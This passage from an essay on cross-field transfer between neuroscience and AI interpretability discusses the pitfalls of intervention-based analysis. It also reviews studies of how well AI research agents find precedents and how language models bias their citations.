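Two people are not enough to show how common this is. Researchers can also carry a method into another field without changing jobs. Olshausen and Hilgetag each co-invented a method and later helped apply it to language models by co-writing a paper with language model researchers.

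The influence of workshops is harder to assess. UniReps and Re-Align bring together researchers who compare representations in brains and machines, but a shared programme doesn't show that anyone changed their methods. BlackboxNLP, which was founded by language researchers, offers a little more evidence. Its 2025 proceedings included Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues' *IPE*, a paper on finding circuits that describes its goal as mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic work had therefore reached the workshop, though by then many language researchers used the label themselves.

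### What artificial networks teach neuroscientists

Less has crossed from machine learning to neuroscience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that findings from mechanistic interpretability had not yet influenced much neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that they should, mainly because they expose weaknesses in neuroscience's tools.

The essay describes neuroscience and machine learning as having swapped aims. Neuroscientists increasingly judge models by how well they predict brain recordings, while machine learning researchers increasingly look for causes. The essay adds that machine learning researchers who don't borrow neuroscience's tools often reinvent similar ones.

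One argument against replacing explanation with prediction uses the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches. A program could use the headaches to predict which patients will improve, but treating the headaches would not change the improvement. A causal explanation must still hold after such an intervention, and researchers must manipulate the parts of the system to find one.

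Manipulation also has problems, several of which researchers found in artificial networks. In the localisation illusion, an intervention leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. Simplified summaries of a network's activity can match its behaviour on familiar data but fail on new data. There is also a mathematical result that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but there are $2^{302}$, or about $8\times10^{90}$, possible sets of them to silence.

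These results matter to neuroscientists because the methods failed under much better conditions than neuroscientists have. If an intervention can mislead someone who has every weight and activation, more complete recordings won't protect a neuroscientist from the same mistake. But these results show the worst case rather than the typical one, and brains may be easier to interpret in some respects. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things and brains have distinct modules, both of which could help.

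According to the essay, neuroscientists keep using the old tools largely because they have no better ones. The zebra finch experiments in their own field had already shown that silencing a brain region can give misleading results. The essay is therefore evidence that an argument has crossed between fields, but not yet that neuroscientists have changed their practice.

### Whether AI search will find precedents

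Many of the precedents in these cases had been published in journals that the later authors had little reason to read. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) expresses hope that AI agents will help, because they can scan far more papers than a person and compare work from different fields.

One encouraging example comes from *Agon* (2026), an automated research system that its developers used to search for work related to a robotics project. The system read the most relevant papers in full, followed their references and the papers that cited them, and repeated this until it found nothing new. In under two hours it found a close precedent that the developers had missed in their manual search. This is the developers' account of their own product, but they had little reason to invent a precedent they had missed.

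Systematic tests of how well AI tools find relevant papers give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues asked AI tools to find the 102 articles behind a published review of a weather pattern. Two coding agents found 82 and 79 of them with a university library login, but only 42 and 15 without it. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports that the best of several research agents missed about half of 19 references chosen by experts. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found 21% of the papers cited by experts, and newer agents reached at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers.

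The strongest current models may do better, but they would still need access to the papers. Many older papers are behind paywalls, and Linnainmaa's thesis on backpropagation was never in print.

Finding a paper is also different from choosing to cite it. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from 166 machine learning papers and asked models to suggest replacements from memory. The real papers GPT-4 suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references.

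Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether this bias depends on fame. They gave eleven models random sets of 30 real abstracts on one machine learning topic, with invented authors and no citation counts, and let them cite at most ten. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23–30% of the citations, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. Models from three companies favoured largely the same papers. Even the best possible combination of the models' choices left 55% of the excess. Eight human experts showed no such shared preference, although one person did most of their work.

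When the models had no limit on citations, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism. Someone looking for precedents would therefore do better to ask a model for every relevant paper than for the ten best.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, hid citation sentences in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements and supply the references. The models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those cited in the original sentences. About 19% of the original citations disagreed with the cited work or contrasted it with the citing paper's own, compared with 11–17% of the models' citations. The models replaced critical sentences with supportive ones 12–31% of the time. A researcher who relied on such text might learn of a method from another field without the warning that came with it.

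They found that human authors tend to cite people close to them in the network of co-authors. The models chose more distant authors, which favours contact between fields.

Studies of what researchers actually do have more encouraging results. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared authors before and after they apparently began writing with AI, with authors who had not as a control group. The adopters became 12% more likely to cite books, and the papers they cited had slightly fewer citations than those they had cited before. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also found longer and more varied reference lists in AI-assisted papers, but warns that some of the extra references may be only weakly relevant.

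These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiments. Algaba's and Liu's groups tested models working from memory, whereas researchers can search and choose what to keep. The people who adopt AI may also differ from those who don't, and the data in Kusumegi's study end in June 2024. The adopters' references were about four months newer on average, which doesn't help a researcher who needs to find a thirty-year-old precedent.

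All the search tests also ask for papers on a topic that the searcher can already name, but in several of the cases here, the earlier work used different words. A better test would give an agent the method from *Neuron Shapley* without its reference list, restrict the search to papers published before 2020, and see whether it finds the lesion studies by Keinan's group. Without the date limit, the agent could copy the connection from later papers that cite both. The Shapley case would be fairly easy, since both groups used Shapley's name. Haufe's correction would be harder to find, because an agent would have to recognise that a formula for reading brain scans also applies to steering a language model.
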